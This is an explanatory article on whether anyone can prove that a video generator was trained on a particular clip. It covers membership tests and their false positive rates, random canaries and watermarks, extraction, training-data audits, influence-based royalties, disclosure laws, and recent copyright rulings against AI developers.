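Zhang and colleagues then define that rate. In their set-up, the developer has collected a dataset $D$ that includes the clip $x$, and flips a coin. On heads, the developer deletes the clip and trains on the rest, $D_0$. On tails, the clip stays in. The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags the clip after heads:

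$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in S\big]$$

$T(f,x)$ is the test's score for the clip on model $f$, and $S$ is the range of scores that count as a flag. The model varies while the clip stays fixed, because training on the same data can produce different models depending on the starting weights, the order of the clips and the noise draws. Measuring the rate therefore requires training many models without the filmmaker's clip and testing each one for her clip.

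Outsiders can't prove that a clip was used because they can't bound the false positive rate. That would take many training runs of a large generator, and outsiders don't know what else is in the dataset or how the developer trained. Even with a leaked recipe, they would have to pay for the runs.

In practice, researchers estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on other clips that weren't in the training data and counting the flags. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which this estimate is badly wrong. When a model trains without the clip $x$, its loss on $x$ is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on any other clip outside the training data is 1 in every run. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will flag none of 1,000 such other clips, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but for $x$ the rate is 50%. The case is contrived, but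 a tester who has only one finished model can't rule out something like it.

### An experiment with the missing model

For a fully documented model, researchers can now train a counterpart that differs only in selected training items. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this for OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data and the order in which they were used. The researchers made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the data. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training and compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

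They could now compare the two models directly on any document. Even so, at a 1% false positive rate, the comparison identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on once, or 8.8% with a refined score. Papers they inserted several times were easier to find, and the test caught most of them once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

Training on some documents also improved the model's fit to related ones. For scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, the model's average gain over its twin model was 0.042 nats per token (a unit of log-likelihood), nearly twice the 0.023 that insertion itself added. Anyone who only compared the two models would have mistaken those papers for training data.

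The experiment does not refute Zhang and colleagues' argument as it applies to commercial models, which have no public twin. It also suggests that, for a clip used once, the test would often be too weak to help even if its error rate could be measured.

### Stand-ins for the missing models

Researchers have proposed three ways to estimate the false positive rate without retraining, and Zhang and colleagues reject them all.

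The most common way to find material that wasn't used in training is to take it from after the model's training cutoff. But newer material also differs from older material in ways that have nothing to do with training, and classifiers that never used the model have beaten the published membership tests by detecting those differences. Zhang and colleagues say this problem would defeat any future test too. Calibrating tests on material known not to be in the training set is still common. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables.

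A tester can narrow the gap by comparing items from just before the cutoff with items from just after it. Meeus and colleagues did this with scientific papers from the months on either side of the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, a language model, and simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart. But the method covers only work published shortly before the cutoff, so it can't help a filmmaker whose shot had already been online for a year. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that some of its training data is newer. And the developer may have downloaded a particular site long before the cutoff, in which case the tester would be looking for clips that could not have been in the training set.

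The remaining proposal, from Maini and colleagues, compares a published work with unpublished versions of it. If the filmmaker shot eight takes of the wave and posted one, she could check whether the model denoises the posted take better than the other seven. But she presumably posted the best take, and a model might denoise a well-composed shot better even if it wasn't trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues' main objection is that publishing a work changes what other people publish. In their example, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every line of the books from its training data, the data would still include encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The model would therefore assign a much higher probability to the real text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, and the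 test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

In the lighthouse case, a festival might put the posted take in its trailer, a commentator might play it full-screen in a reaction video, and other filmmakers might go to the headland to restage it. If the developer excludes the filmmaker's upload but keeps all of these other videos, the model will probably still fit the posted take better than the other seven takes.

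That is a false positive if she means her file. If she claims only that the developer trained on some copy of her footage, the test is right, because the trailer and the reaction video contain it. The restaged shots contain none of her footage, but they still tilt the comparison in her favour. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that even under a looser definition that counts near neighbours as members, someone who plants data in a language model's training set can make a test give the wrong answer about a chosen item.

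### How a developer could answer a flag

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor shows the judge a list of images flagged as training data and a low false positive rate, measured on the auditor's own data. The developer then collects images that closely resemble the flagged ones but were certainly not in the training set, and asks the judge to run the auditor's test on them.

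Rezaei and Liu searched a public collection for the nearest neighbours of images that tests had flagged as training data for small image classifiers. On one classifier, a test's false positive rate was 0.003% on ordinary images and about 1,800 times higher, or 5 to 6%, on the neighbours. Two other tests that started with very low false positive rates had rates 32 and 385 times higher on the neighbours. Rezaei and Liu compare this with firearms examination, where examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time when the gun that fired the bullet was always among the candidates, and 1.5% of the time in a study where it might not be.

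Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests detect a type of image that the model has memorized but can't reliably pick out the specific image it trained on. At a 5% rate, a flag is still some evidence, though far weaker than the auditor claimed. Their classifiers were badly overfitted (the one above scored 97% on its training images and 58% on new ones), so the exact ratios probably don't apply to video generators. The tactic still applies, though, and if the filmmaker's clip is flagged, the developer's lawyers will look for other visitors' recordings of the same wave.

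A developer might also produce a training log that leaves the clip out. The log lists the batch of examples used at each step and the resulting weights, so that a third party can repeat the steps and check them. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how to forge one. Wherever the disputed example appears in a batch, the forger draws 200 batches that don't contain it and substitutes the one whose gradient is closest to the original's. The weights after that step are almost the same, so the log passes the check.

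This worked for at least 98.8% of the examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The networks had at most 5.75 million weights, and nobody seems to have tried it on a video generator. But a log that passes the check shows only that the model could have been trained without the clip, not that it was.

The forgery fails for outliers because no batch of other examples moves the weights in quite the same direction. A developer would therefore find it hardest to deny training on a clip unlike anything else in the dataset.

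### A mark drawn at random

The sound alternatives don't need models trained without the clip, because the randomness comes from the owner instead of the training run. Before publishing, the owner picks a mark at random from a list $\mathcal{X}$ and puts it in the work. Zhang and colleagues call such a mark a canary. Later, the owner uses the finished model to score every mark on the list, for example by its loss, and ranks them. If the chosen mark is among the top $k$, the owner concludes that the model trained on the marked work.

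The false positive rate of this test is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. If the draw did not affect a model's training, it did not affect how the model ranks the marks either. At most $k$ marks can be in the top $k$, and the owner drew one mark uniformly at random, so the chance that it was one of those $k$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This holds for every model unaffected by the draw, and therefore on average over all of them, so the test doesn't require knowing how the developer trained the model.

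If the owner draws one of 1,000 possible marks and that mark must rank first, the false accusation rate is at most 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Accepting any rank in the top ten raises that limit to 1%. The limit holds even for an unusual model. A model might happen to fit mark 417 very well, but that would cause a false accusation only if the owner had drawn 417.

The bound holds only if the owner draws the mark uniformly at random and the choice of mark affects the training data only through the marked work and its copies. The mark should therefore be something that nobody will discuss or imitate. Before testing, the owner should also record the list, the draw and the scoring rule with somebody trustworthy. Trying five scoring rules and reporting the best one would raise the bound from 0.1% to 0.5%.

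An owner with several works can combine weak results. *RepoMark* (2025), a method for program code, makes several equivalent versions of each file, publishes one at random and keeps the rest private. It then ranks the published version's loss among all the versions, with 1 as the lowest, and adds up the ranks across files. With three clips and ten versions of each, there are 1,000 possible combinations of ranks, all equally likely if the model never saw the clips. Ranks of 1, 2 and 1 add up to 4, and only four combinations add up to 4 or less, so the chance of a total this low would be 0.4%.

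Banaei and colleagues also used pairs of versions and a coin flip in their experiment. By comparing the model with its exact twin, they needed only 13 pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate, but the same comparison could rarely show whether a single document had been used. They needed 14 pairs when they compared against an independently retrained model, and 87 when they compared against the published version from before the training stage. The method is therefore more useful to the owner of a stock library than to someone with a single clip.

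### Getting a mark into the frames

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a canary made from a random string hidden in the code of a news page. That string would never reach a video generator, which is trained on the frames and, increasingly, on captions that another model writes, so a video canary has to be in the frames.

The filmmaker could plant three small flags on the rocks, each in one of ten colours, for 1,000 combinations. She would need to make all 1,000 versions with the same editing software before picking one at random to publish. If she filmed the real flags and edited only the alternatives, the published version might rank first because it looked more natural than the rest. With an open model, she could compare the model's loss on each version. With a commercial service, she could generate many videos of a lighthouse with three flags and rank the combinations by how often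 they appear, placing her own below any it ties with.

The bound limits false accusations but not the chance of missing a real use. A generator that sees the flags once among 15 million clips will probably not learn their colours. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) describes a method that marks images with random colour stripes. Each of 100 users marked 25 images, or 0.1% of the training set. The same share of 15 million clips would be 15,000.

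An invisible watermark spreads the mark over the whole work and uses a secret key instead of the flags. The method is well developed for text. The key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and marked text contains more green words than would be expected by chance. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage had 28 green words where about nine were expected, and the probability of that happening by chance was 7 in 100 trillion. A language model trained on marked text also uses more green words, and a test can detect this when as little as 5% of the training text is marked. Researchers call a mark "radioactive" if it passes into a model's outputs in this way.

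Most image and video generators use a compressed latent, where the mark often disappears. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on marked images and looked for the marks in its outputs. Detection was no better than guessing, even after 800 training passes over a single marked image. The encoder filtered out the mark from one method, Recipe, as fine detail. Other marks survived the encoder but disappeared while the model learned to remove noise from the latent.

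Recipe and another mark, Tree-Ring, did pass into small models that work directly on pixels, and some other marks survive fine-tuning even in Stable Diffusion. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, compared four marks that owners can put on existing images. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HMARK*, hid an eight-bit message in 10,000 pictures of faces by slightly changing features such as a person's apparent age or make-up. The table shows how often researchers detected some of these marks in pictures from a model trained on marked images. The first two rows give detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, so guessing would score 1%. The others give accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

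| Mark | Tested by | Model trained on the marked images | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Meintz and colleagues | small pixel model | 82.5% |
| Recipe | Meintz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% |
| DiffusionShield | Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | close to 100% |
| SIREN | Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | about 50% |
| HMARK | Li and colleagues | pixel model of faces | 98.6% |

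DiffusionShield offers owners the most encouraging result. Its mark was still detectable when only a fifth of the fine-tuning images carried it, and after JPEG compression, blurring and added noise. It may have succeeded where Recipe failed because its mark is stronger, as fine-tuning on marked images generally made the generated pictures worse. However, the same team built a removal method that erased the marks completely without harming the fine-tuning. It is unclear whether HMARK's mark would survive a latent encoder, because the face model used to test it doesn't have one.

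Proof also requires a bounded false positive rate, which has to come from a random key, not from high accuracy. HMARK's eight bits allow 256 messages. If the owner draws one at random and the detector must read exactly that message from the suspect model, the false positive rate is at most 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026) report in *SERUM* that they could still detect their mark in the outputs of models fine-tuned on marked pictures. But the mark goes into the random noise from which a generator starts, so only AI-generated pictures can carry it. A company could use it to find out whether a competitor had trained on its generator's output. The same goes for *BitMark* (2025), which marks the output of image generators that work piece by piece instead of removing noise.

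The closest work on video is *VICTOR* (2025), which tests whether a video recognition model was trained on a particular dataset. It marks selected clips with nearly invisible changes before publication, and it was correct in every test across two datasets and three models. But a video generator would have to reproduce the mark in new footage, whereas a recognition model only returns labels. There seems to be no published test of a training mark on a video generator.

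Testing for use by marking a clip before upload would be demanding because the mark has to survive processing. The hosting site compresses the upload, and the developer's software cuts, resizes and sometimes crops it. A video encoder like Wan's, unlike an image encoder, then merges several frames into one position, so a mark that flickers from frame to frame could average out. Large, steady features of the scene seem most likely to survive, but viewers would also notice them most easily.

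### Footage that is already online

The filmmaker can't mark a shot she posted two years ago. Marking a new upload would not help, because a developer may already have the old one. Her remaining option is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the shot.

Zhang and colleagues treat extraction as another ranking test. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts that the tester tries and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of outputs that would be plausible for them. If those outputs are about equally likely for a model that never saw the work, the false positive rate is roughly

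$$\text{FPR}\lesssim\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

A matching output proves nothing about training if the prompt contains the work, because the obvious output is then a copy. This is the case when a chatbot is asked to repeat a random string, and giving a video generator a still from the disputed shot is nearly the same. A long, unusual match from a short, unrelated prompt is strong evidence, because so many other outputs were possible.

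In video, each new random start is another attempt at a match, so 1,000 prompts with 100 starts each make 100,000 attempts. If there were 10 billion equally plausible lighthouse videos, the chance of a coincidental match would be about 1 in 100,000. With a looser test that accepts any of 1,000 different videos as a match, the chance rises to about 1 in 100.

Nobody can count the plausible lighthouse videos, and they aren't equally likely, so the output has to match the clip in surface detail, frame after frame, as well as in the tower and the direction of the wave. For outputs that long and unusual, Zhang and colleagues consider the false positive rate zero for practical purposes, though they can't calculate it.

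Extraction proves that the developer trained on some copy of the footage, possibly the fan's repost or the festival trailer. It also links the footage to an output, which a membership test doesn't do. But it works only on clips the model has memorized. If the filmmaker runs thousands of prompts and gets nothing like her shot, she learns almost nothing about whether the developer used it.

A membership test can save an investigator some work. Published extraction attacks generate huge numbers of outputs and use such a test to choose which ones to inspect. This doesn't require knowing the test's exact false positive rate, because someone then checks each candidate against the original.

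## Audits these methods could support

What someone can learn about the lighthouse video depends on their access to the system that made it. A subscriber sees only finished videos, while an engineer at the company can open the training set. The table orders audits by the access they require, and each audit also requires the access listed in the rows above it.

| Access | Claims it can test | Method | Error | Cost | What the developer could dispute |
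|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Copying; membership if the model reproduces the clip | Similarity scores, extraction, VidLeaks | AUC of 0.995 on given pairs, unknown for look-alikes; VidLeaks catches 5% to 62% of members at a 1% false positive rate | Fees for a few thousand videos | Similar footage exists; the user supplied a still; the tester left out failed attempts |
| Noise predictions on chosen inputs | Membership | LoFIT; ranking of marks placed before upload | AUC of 0.60 to 0.95 on fine-tuned video models; a known limit on false positives for random marks | 24 network runs per clip for LoFIT | Nobody has measured the false positive rate on this model |
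| Weights | Dependence, as an estimate | Influence scores | Untested for tracing a video to its source | About a minute of processor time per clip for a small model | A clip can score highly without having been in training |
| Training set and logs | Membership directly; copying of any training clip | Search by file and by embedding | Misses deleted files and heavily altered copies | About 30,000 processor hours to index 100 million clips | The match is to somebody else's copy, or a filter removed it |
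| Retraining | Dependence | Training with and without the footage | Depends on the number of repeated runs | Several full training runs | The examiner removed the wrong group of clips |

### What an outsider can test

If the filmmaker has only the generator's outputs, she first scores how closely the lighthouse video matches her shot and other visitors' footage from the same headland. Then she tries to make the generator reproduce her shot, perhaps by writing 100 prompts about lighthouses in storms, without mentioning anything particular to her take, and generating 50 videos from each. At an assumed 50 cents per video, this costs $2,500. If one of the 5,000 videos matches her shot frame after frame, down to the droplets on her lens, the developer almost certainly trained on some copy of it. She should keep the other 4,999 as a record of how many attempts the match took.

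Litigants already fight over failed attempts. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney, whose service generates images and video. The studios agreed to identify the prompts behind the images in their complaints, but the court did not make them disclose the prompts that produced nothing they used there, according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). With famous characters this matters little, since nobody would put a detailed likeness of a cartoon hero down to chance. With a lighthouse, a match on the tenth attempt is much stronger evidence than a match on the hundred-thousandth, and a developer who sees only the successes can't tell which it was. (If the tester used a known account, the developer could count the attempts in its own records.)

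The second level of access, noise predictions, is a modest demand for a court or regulator to make, because the weights can stay on the company's servers. The auditor sends in a noisy clip and a caption and gets back the network's prediction. The network works on latents, so the company must also share its encoder or run it for the auditor. Before relying on any result, the auditor needs to confirm that the company has connected the right model, for example by having the model regenerate the disputed video from the logged prompt and starting noise.

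For the filmmaker's old, unmarked shot, this access allows a LoFIT test. If the result were positive, the developer would respond by running the test on other visitors' videos. The access is more useful for footage with a random mark, such as the three coloured flags. The filmmaker could rank all 1,000 colour combinations by having the network denoise each version with the same 100 noise draws, which takes 100,000 network runs.

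Someone with a model's weights, which are public for Wan, can also generate videos without paying fees and stop unpromising attempts early. At the speed of Chen and colleagues' one-step copying signal, the filmmaker could screen 10,000 prompts in about two hours and then focus on the ones it flags.

The weights also let her compute influence scores, but a high score can't show that the developers ever had her clip. The weights are therefore more useful for finding a memorized copy than for proving anything without one.

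### What takes the developer's data

An examiner with access to the training set can search for the clip directly instead of inferring from the model's behaviour whether it was included. For the lighthouse shot, the examiner would search by upload address, file and embedding, and might find that the filmmaker's upload was downloaded but filtered out of the final set, while the fan's repost passed the same filter. The developer could then truthfully deny training on her file even though it had trained on her footage.

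Request logs can also show whether the user gave the generator a still from the claimant's shot, which the finished video can't settle. Training logs show which version of the dataset went into which model. Both kinds of log come from the developer under suspicion, who could have deleted clips before the search or forged a training log, which Kong and colleagues showed is possible for small networks. A developer could make deletions detectable by having an independent party record a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset when training begins.

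Only retraining directly tests whether the generated video depends on the filmmaker's footage. The test compares models retrained without any copy of that footage to models retrained without an equal number of lighthouse clips by other people. If the generator originally took 1,000 processors a month to train, three runs of each kind would occupy them for six months. Nobody will do that over one shot, but it is realistic for a fine-tuned model, or for a model built from separate add-ons that allow exact removal of a source.

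### Searching for near-copies and opted-out footage

A developer can search its own training set for near-copies of each output, an audit no outsider can run. A collection the size of Movie Gen's has about 100 million clips and a billion images. Indexing five frames from each clip along with the images gives 1.5 billion pictures. Their embeddings, at 512 four-byte numbers each, take up about 3 terabytes. Compressing each embedding to 64 bytes reduces that to 96 gigabytes but makes the search less accurate. The search returns the closest pictures, a slower comparison checks whether neighbouring frames also match, and a person reviews the remaining matches.

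The larger the index, the stricter the threshold for a match has to be. If two unrelated frames pass the threshold once in 10 billion comparisons, checking a 16-frame output against 1.5 billion images (24 billion comparisons) would produce two or three accidental matches on average.

The developer can measure how often the search for copied footage makes mistakes. To estimate how many copies it misses, engineers could pass 1,000 training clips through the model's own encoder and decoder, crop or mirror some of them, and count how many the search recovers. To test for false matches, they could search for footage that staff shot after the company finished collecting training data. Nothing in the training set can be a copy of that footage, so any match is false. If staff footage of a headland brings up a filmmaker's shot of the same place, many generated videos will also match her shot without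 having copied it.

This search tests for copying, whether of a photograph or a clip, and a company could run it before releasing each video. It would miss a wave whose movement, but not its setting, came from her shot.

The same index can help answer a membership question: whether opted-out footage was kept out of the training set. European copyright law lets rights holders reserve their work from text and data mining, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Checking upload addresses is not enough, because the filmmaker's own site may carry a machine-readable reservation that is missing from the fan's repost. A crawler that follows every reservation it finds can still collect her shot from the repost.

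An auditor should search by content and test the search with planted items. Suppose she mixes 300 altered copies of known training clips into a list of 10,000 opted-out clips, and the search finds 270 of the 300. The search catches about 90% of copies, so if it finds 18 opted-out clips in the training set, the true number is probably about 20. If it finds none, there could still be one, but the search would miss both of two independent copies only 1% of the time. These figures hold only if the planted alterations resemble those that reposters make.

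The developer might reply that it collected the footage before the owner opted out, so the audit also needs collection dates. A stock library that doesn't trust the developer's search could run its own check by marking its clips at random before publication, though no one has yet shown that such a mark survives in a video generator's outputs.

### Finding the clips behind a fault

Suppose a studio fine-tunes Wan on 10,000 licensed clips, and in some of the new videos waves run backwards, from the rocks out to sea. The studio has the list of clips, so it knows which ones it used for fine-tuning, and no one has a reason to hide the cause of the error.

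The studio should first check whether the fault came from pretraining by running the original Wan on the same prompts and starting noise. If the original model doesn't show the fault, the studio can use the faulty videos as queries and rank the 10,000 clips with MOTIVE, which takes about 150 processor hours. Watching the top 200 might reveal that a supplier delivered a batch of clips in reverse.

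To check whether the 200 top-ranked clips caused the fault, the studio removes them and fine-tunes again from the original model, then repeats the process with 200 random clips removed instead. Each version of the model has to generate many test videos, because the fault appears in only some of them. If 60 of 200 test videos were faulty at first, 8 after the targeted removal and 58 after the random one, the top-ranked clips were responsible. If about 60 are faulty after either removal, the ranking was wrong or other clips taught the model the same thing. The MOTIVE paper does not test this use.

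The studio can also search without influence scores by fine-tuning on each half of the data separately, keeping the half that produces the fault, and splitting that half again. Four rounds take eight runs and leave 625 clips, which a person can watch in under an hour at five seconds each. If both halves produce the fault, its source is spread through the data, and the studio would do better to look for what the faulty clips have in common.

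The method works equally well for harmful behaviour, such as a fine-tuned model that keeps giving strangers the face of one real person.

### Paying contributors by influence

Some companies sell attribution as a way to share revenue. Bria, which trains image generators on licensed pictures, says it pays data owners according to their influence on the outputs. ProRata, whose answer engine draws on licensed articles, says it calculates the percentage of an answer that came from each source. ProRata has the easier task because a system that looks up articles while it writes can log which ones it used, whereas a video generator does not look up its training files while generating a clip.

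A product can measure how closely a generated video resembles a catalogue by comparing their embeddings, which needs no access to the generator. Alternatively, it can compute influence scores from the generator's weights or, as TIDE does, train a network to imitate those scores. With either method, the product then has to choose how to convert the scores into percentages, because the scores do not determine this.

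Suppose the filmmaker's shot and the fan's repost each score 0.30 for the lighthouse video, and two other clips score 0.20 each. Dividing each score by the total gives the filmmaker 30%. Squaring the scores first, so that strong matches count for more, gives her 35%. If the vendor counts all 15 million training clips and the others average only 0.001 each, their scores add up to about 15,000 and her share falls to about 0.002%. Most vendors would presumably pay for only the top few clips, in which case her income would depend more on how many clips they pay for than on her score.

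Percentages that always add up to 100 also hide the possibility that no single clip mattered much. Murata and colleagues' design for separate add-ons reserves a share for the base model, and a royalty scheme could do the same. With a reserve of 1.0 in the example, the four clips would split half the money and the filmmaker would get 15%.

Payment also gives contributors a reason to game the measure. If a scheme pays for resemblance to outputs, a contributor could generate popular videos, upload them to the catalogue and collect royalties. Paying only for clips that were in the training set would prevent this, but contributors could still gain a smaller amount by uploading the same shot ten times.

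A vendor's figure such as "12% of this video" is unverified until the vendor retrains a model and shows that removing the credited clips changes the output more than removing other clips. Even a good average result would not establish that each contributor gets the right share, as Murata and colleagues showed with twin sources.

A company can avoid these problems by paying contributors for having their work in the training set. Adobe has paid a bonus to stock contributors whose work trained its Firefly models, based on how many files they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. Contributors can check the payment against their own records, but it doesn't depend on whether their footage helped the model.

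### What disclosure laws provide

The two main disclosure laws concern membership, and neither requires attribution evidence. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a text-to-video model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

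The most useful part for the filmmaker is a list of websites. The Commission's template asks providers that scraped the web to name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took, with a shorter list for small companies. If she posted the shot on a large video site, that site may well be on the list, but her personal website almost certainly won't be.

If a developer lists a site as a source of training footage, a video on that site is more likely to have been used, but the listing doesn't prove that it was. If the video's owner also learns that the developer took one in 50 of the site's videos, a positive result from a test as good as VidLeaks was on Mira would raise the chance that her video is in the training set from 2% to about 20%.

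California's AB 2013 covers generative systems released since the start of 2022. The 12 topics developers must disclose include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data include copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when the developer collected them. A developer might name a stock agency as an owner. The filmmaker could learn that the developer stopped collecting data before she posted her video, which would rule it out if the dates are right. Neither law gives her a way to submit a clip and find out whether it was used for training.

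### Training data in litigation

Lawsuits have gone further than either law. In the rulings described here, the courts relied on outputs, admissions and, increasingly, access to the data. None of the rulings rested on an influence score or a membership test.

Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) noted that the studios built their cases against Midjourney and MiniMax around what the services generate, while most earlier suits had concerned training. The studios also allege that the companies copied their works to train the models, and they have obtained unusually broad access to Midjourney's training data for that claim. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a magistrate judge approved an agreement on 29 September 2026 under which Midjourney must hand over a complete copy of the image and video data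 behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. The copy goes into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control and Midjourney can't see into.

The main weakness of an audit that relies on the developer's data is that the developer may leave something out. To guard against this, the agreement requires Midjourney to list every place where it stores the data and to supply a manifest. A named person, whom the studios may question, must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The sides split the transfer and storage costs.

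The arrangement follows from Midjourney's choice in November 2025 to use a rule that lets a party answer written questions by producing records in which the other side can find the answers. This left the searching to the studios. The handover includes captions, metadata and any embeddings that Midjourney kept. The embeddings could reduce the work of searching if the studios' experts know which network produced them. With these materials the studios can check whether each film was in the training data and look for the training images closest to any output. Testing whether an output depended on a film would require retraining the model.

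In a separate case, visual artists are suing Midjourney, Stability AI and others. Midjourney had substantially finished producing the relevant training data by January 2026, partly on hard drives, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026). A month earlier, the artists, who had asked for a detailed account of how Midjourney trains its models, complained that it had given only high-level descriptions of the filters it "typically applies", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025). The complaint is sound for membership testing, because "typically" leaves open whether a particular picture got through the filters.

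In May 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the copyright suit that Disney and other studios brought against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. The judge relied on sample videos that the studios' lawyers had made with Hailuo, and found it plausible that the service readily produces infringing images on request, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The studios also pointed out that MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with their characters. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the claims of direct and secondary infringement can both proceed. The judge ruled only that the allegations were plausible, so the studios still have to prove them.

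The output claims in both suits depend on the copying of characters rather than clips. American law protects a sufficiently distinctive character separately from the films it appears in, so the studios don't have to identify the film or shot an output came from. The filmmaker, by contrast, can't claim the look of a storm or of somebody else's lighthouse, so she would have to show that the generated video reproduces what she contributed, such as the framing and the timing of the take.

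Midjourney is also trying to narrow its case, relying on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limits internet providers' liability for what their customers do. The studios reply that the ruling doesn't protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion concerns who is responsible for users' outputs, so tracing those outputs to their sources would not decide it.

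Video creators are making a claim that comes before any of the three. In the autumn of 2026, judges allowed suits by YouTubers to proceed against ByteDance (Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*) and the video company Runway (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). The plaintiffs in both suits accuse the companies of scraping videos to train their generators. The judge in the ByteDance case found it plausible that the company had got around some of YouTube's technical protections. The download record is the important evidence for a claim like that. If a company downloaded the filmmaker's shot that way and a blur filter then discarded it, she might still have a claim, even though the shot was never in the training set.

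### Whether a model contains copies

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 on whether a trained model can itself be a copy. The English case was a High Court suit by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion (High Court, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025)). Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial, partly because it struggled to prove that the training took place in Britain (Wilkins, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (2025)). It argued instead that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy that Stability had imported.

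Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument because the weights do not store any of Getty's pictures and never have. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she noted evidence that Stability had used Getty's works in training, probably in the United States. But she held that copying pictures during development was "of no relevance" to whether the finished weights were a copy, in a passage quoted in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). Getty did win a limited trademark claim over outputs that carried its watermarks, and that claim needed no attribution method beyond reading the watermarks.

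A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs in plain requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and got them back exactly or with small changes. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that comparing these outputs with the original lyrics was enough to convince the court, without any knowledge of the training data, that the model had memorized them. The court treated lyrics that could be reproduced this way as physically fixed in the model, and therefore as copies.

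GEMA relied on extraction, the only kind of evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept for works already published without a mark. The request named the song but contained none of its words. If a 30-word chorus had only three plausible choices for each word, there would be about 206 trillion possible choruses, so a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The filmmaker would need a comparable match in video, where nobody can count the alternatives.

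The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA showed that the model could output nine particular works, while Getty's surviving copyright claim concerned the model as a whole and did not depend on recovering any picture from it. A claimant who could make Stable Diffusion reproduce a photograph would have a better argument than Getty had, but it would still be difficult to win because the English judge described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns.

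The Munich court extended its view to sound on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs at issue, so the dispute was about copying and whether the model had memorized them. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the decision the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can create liability in Germany.

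The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. That may be reasonable for famous melodies, but a judge comparing two lighthouse videos by eye would not know how alike two independent recordings of the same tower usually look, and would need an expert to measure it.

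These European rulings may not last. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in December 2025, according to MME (2026), which expects the question could reach the EU's Court of Justice. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). An adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. His opinion doesn't bind the court, but if the judges follow it, a European claimant might have a case when an output is close enough to their work, without showing what the weights contain.
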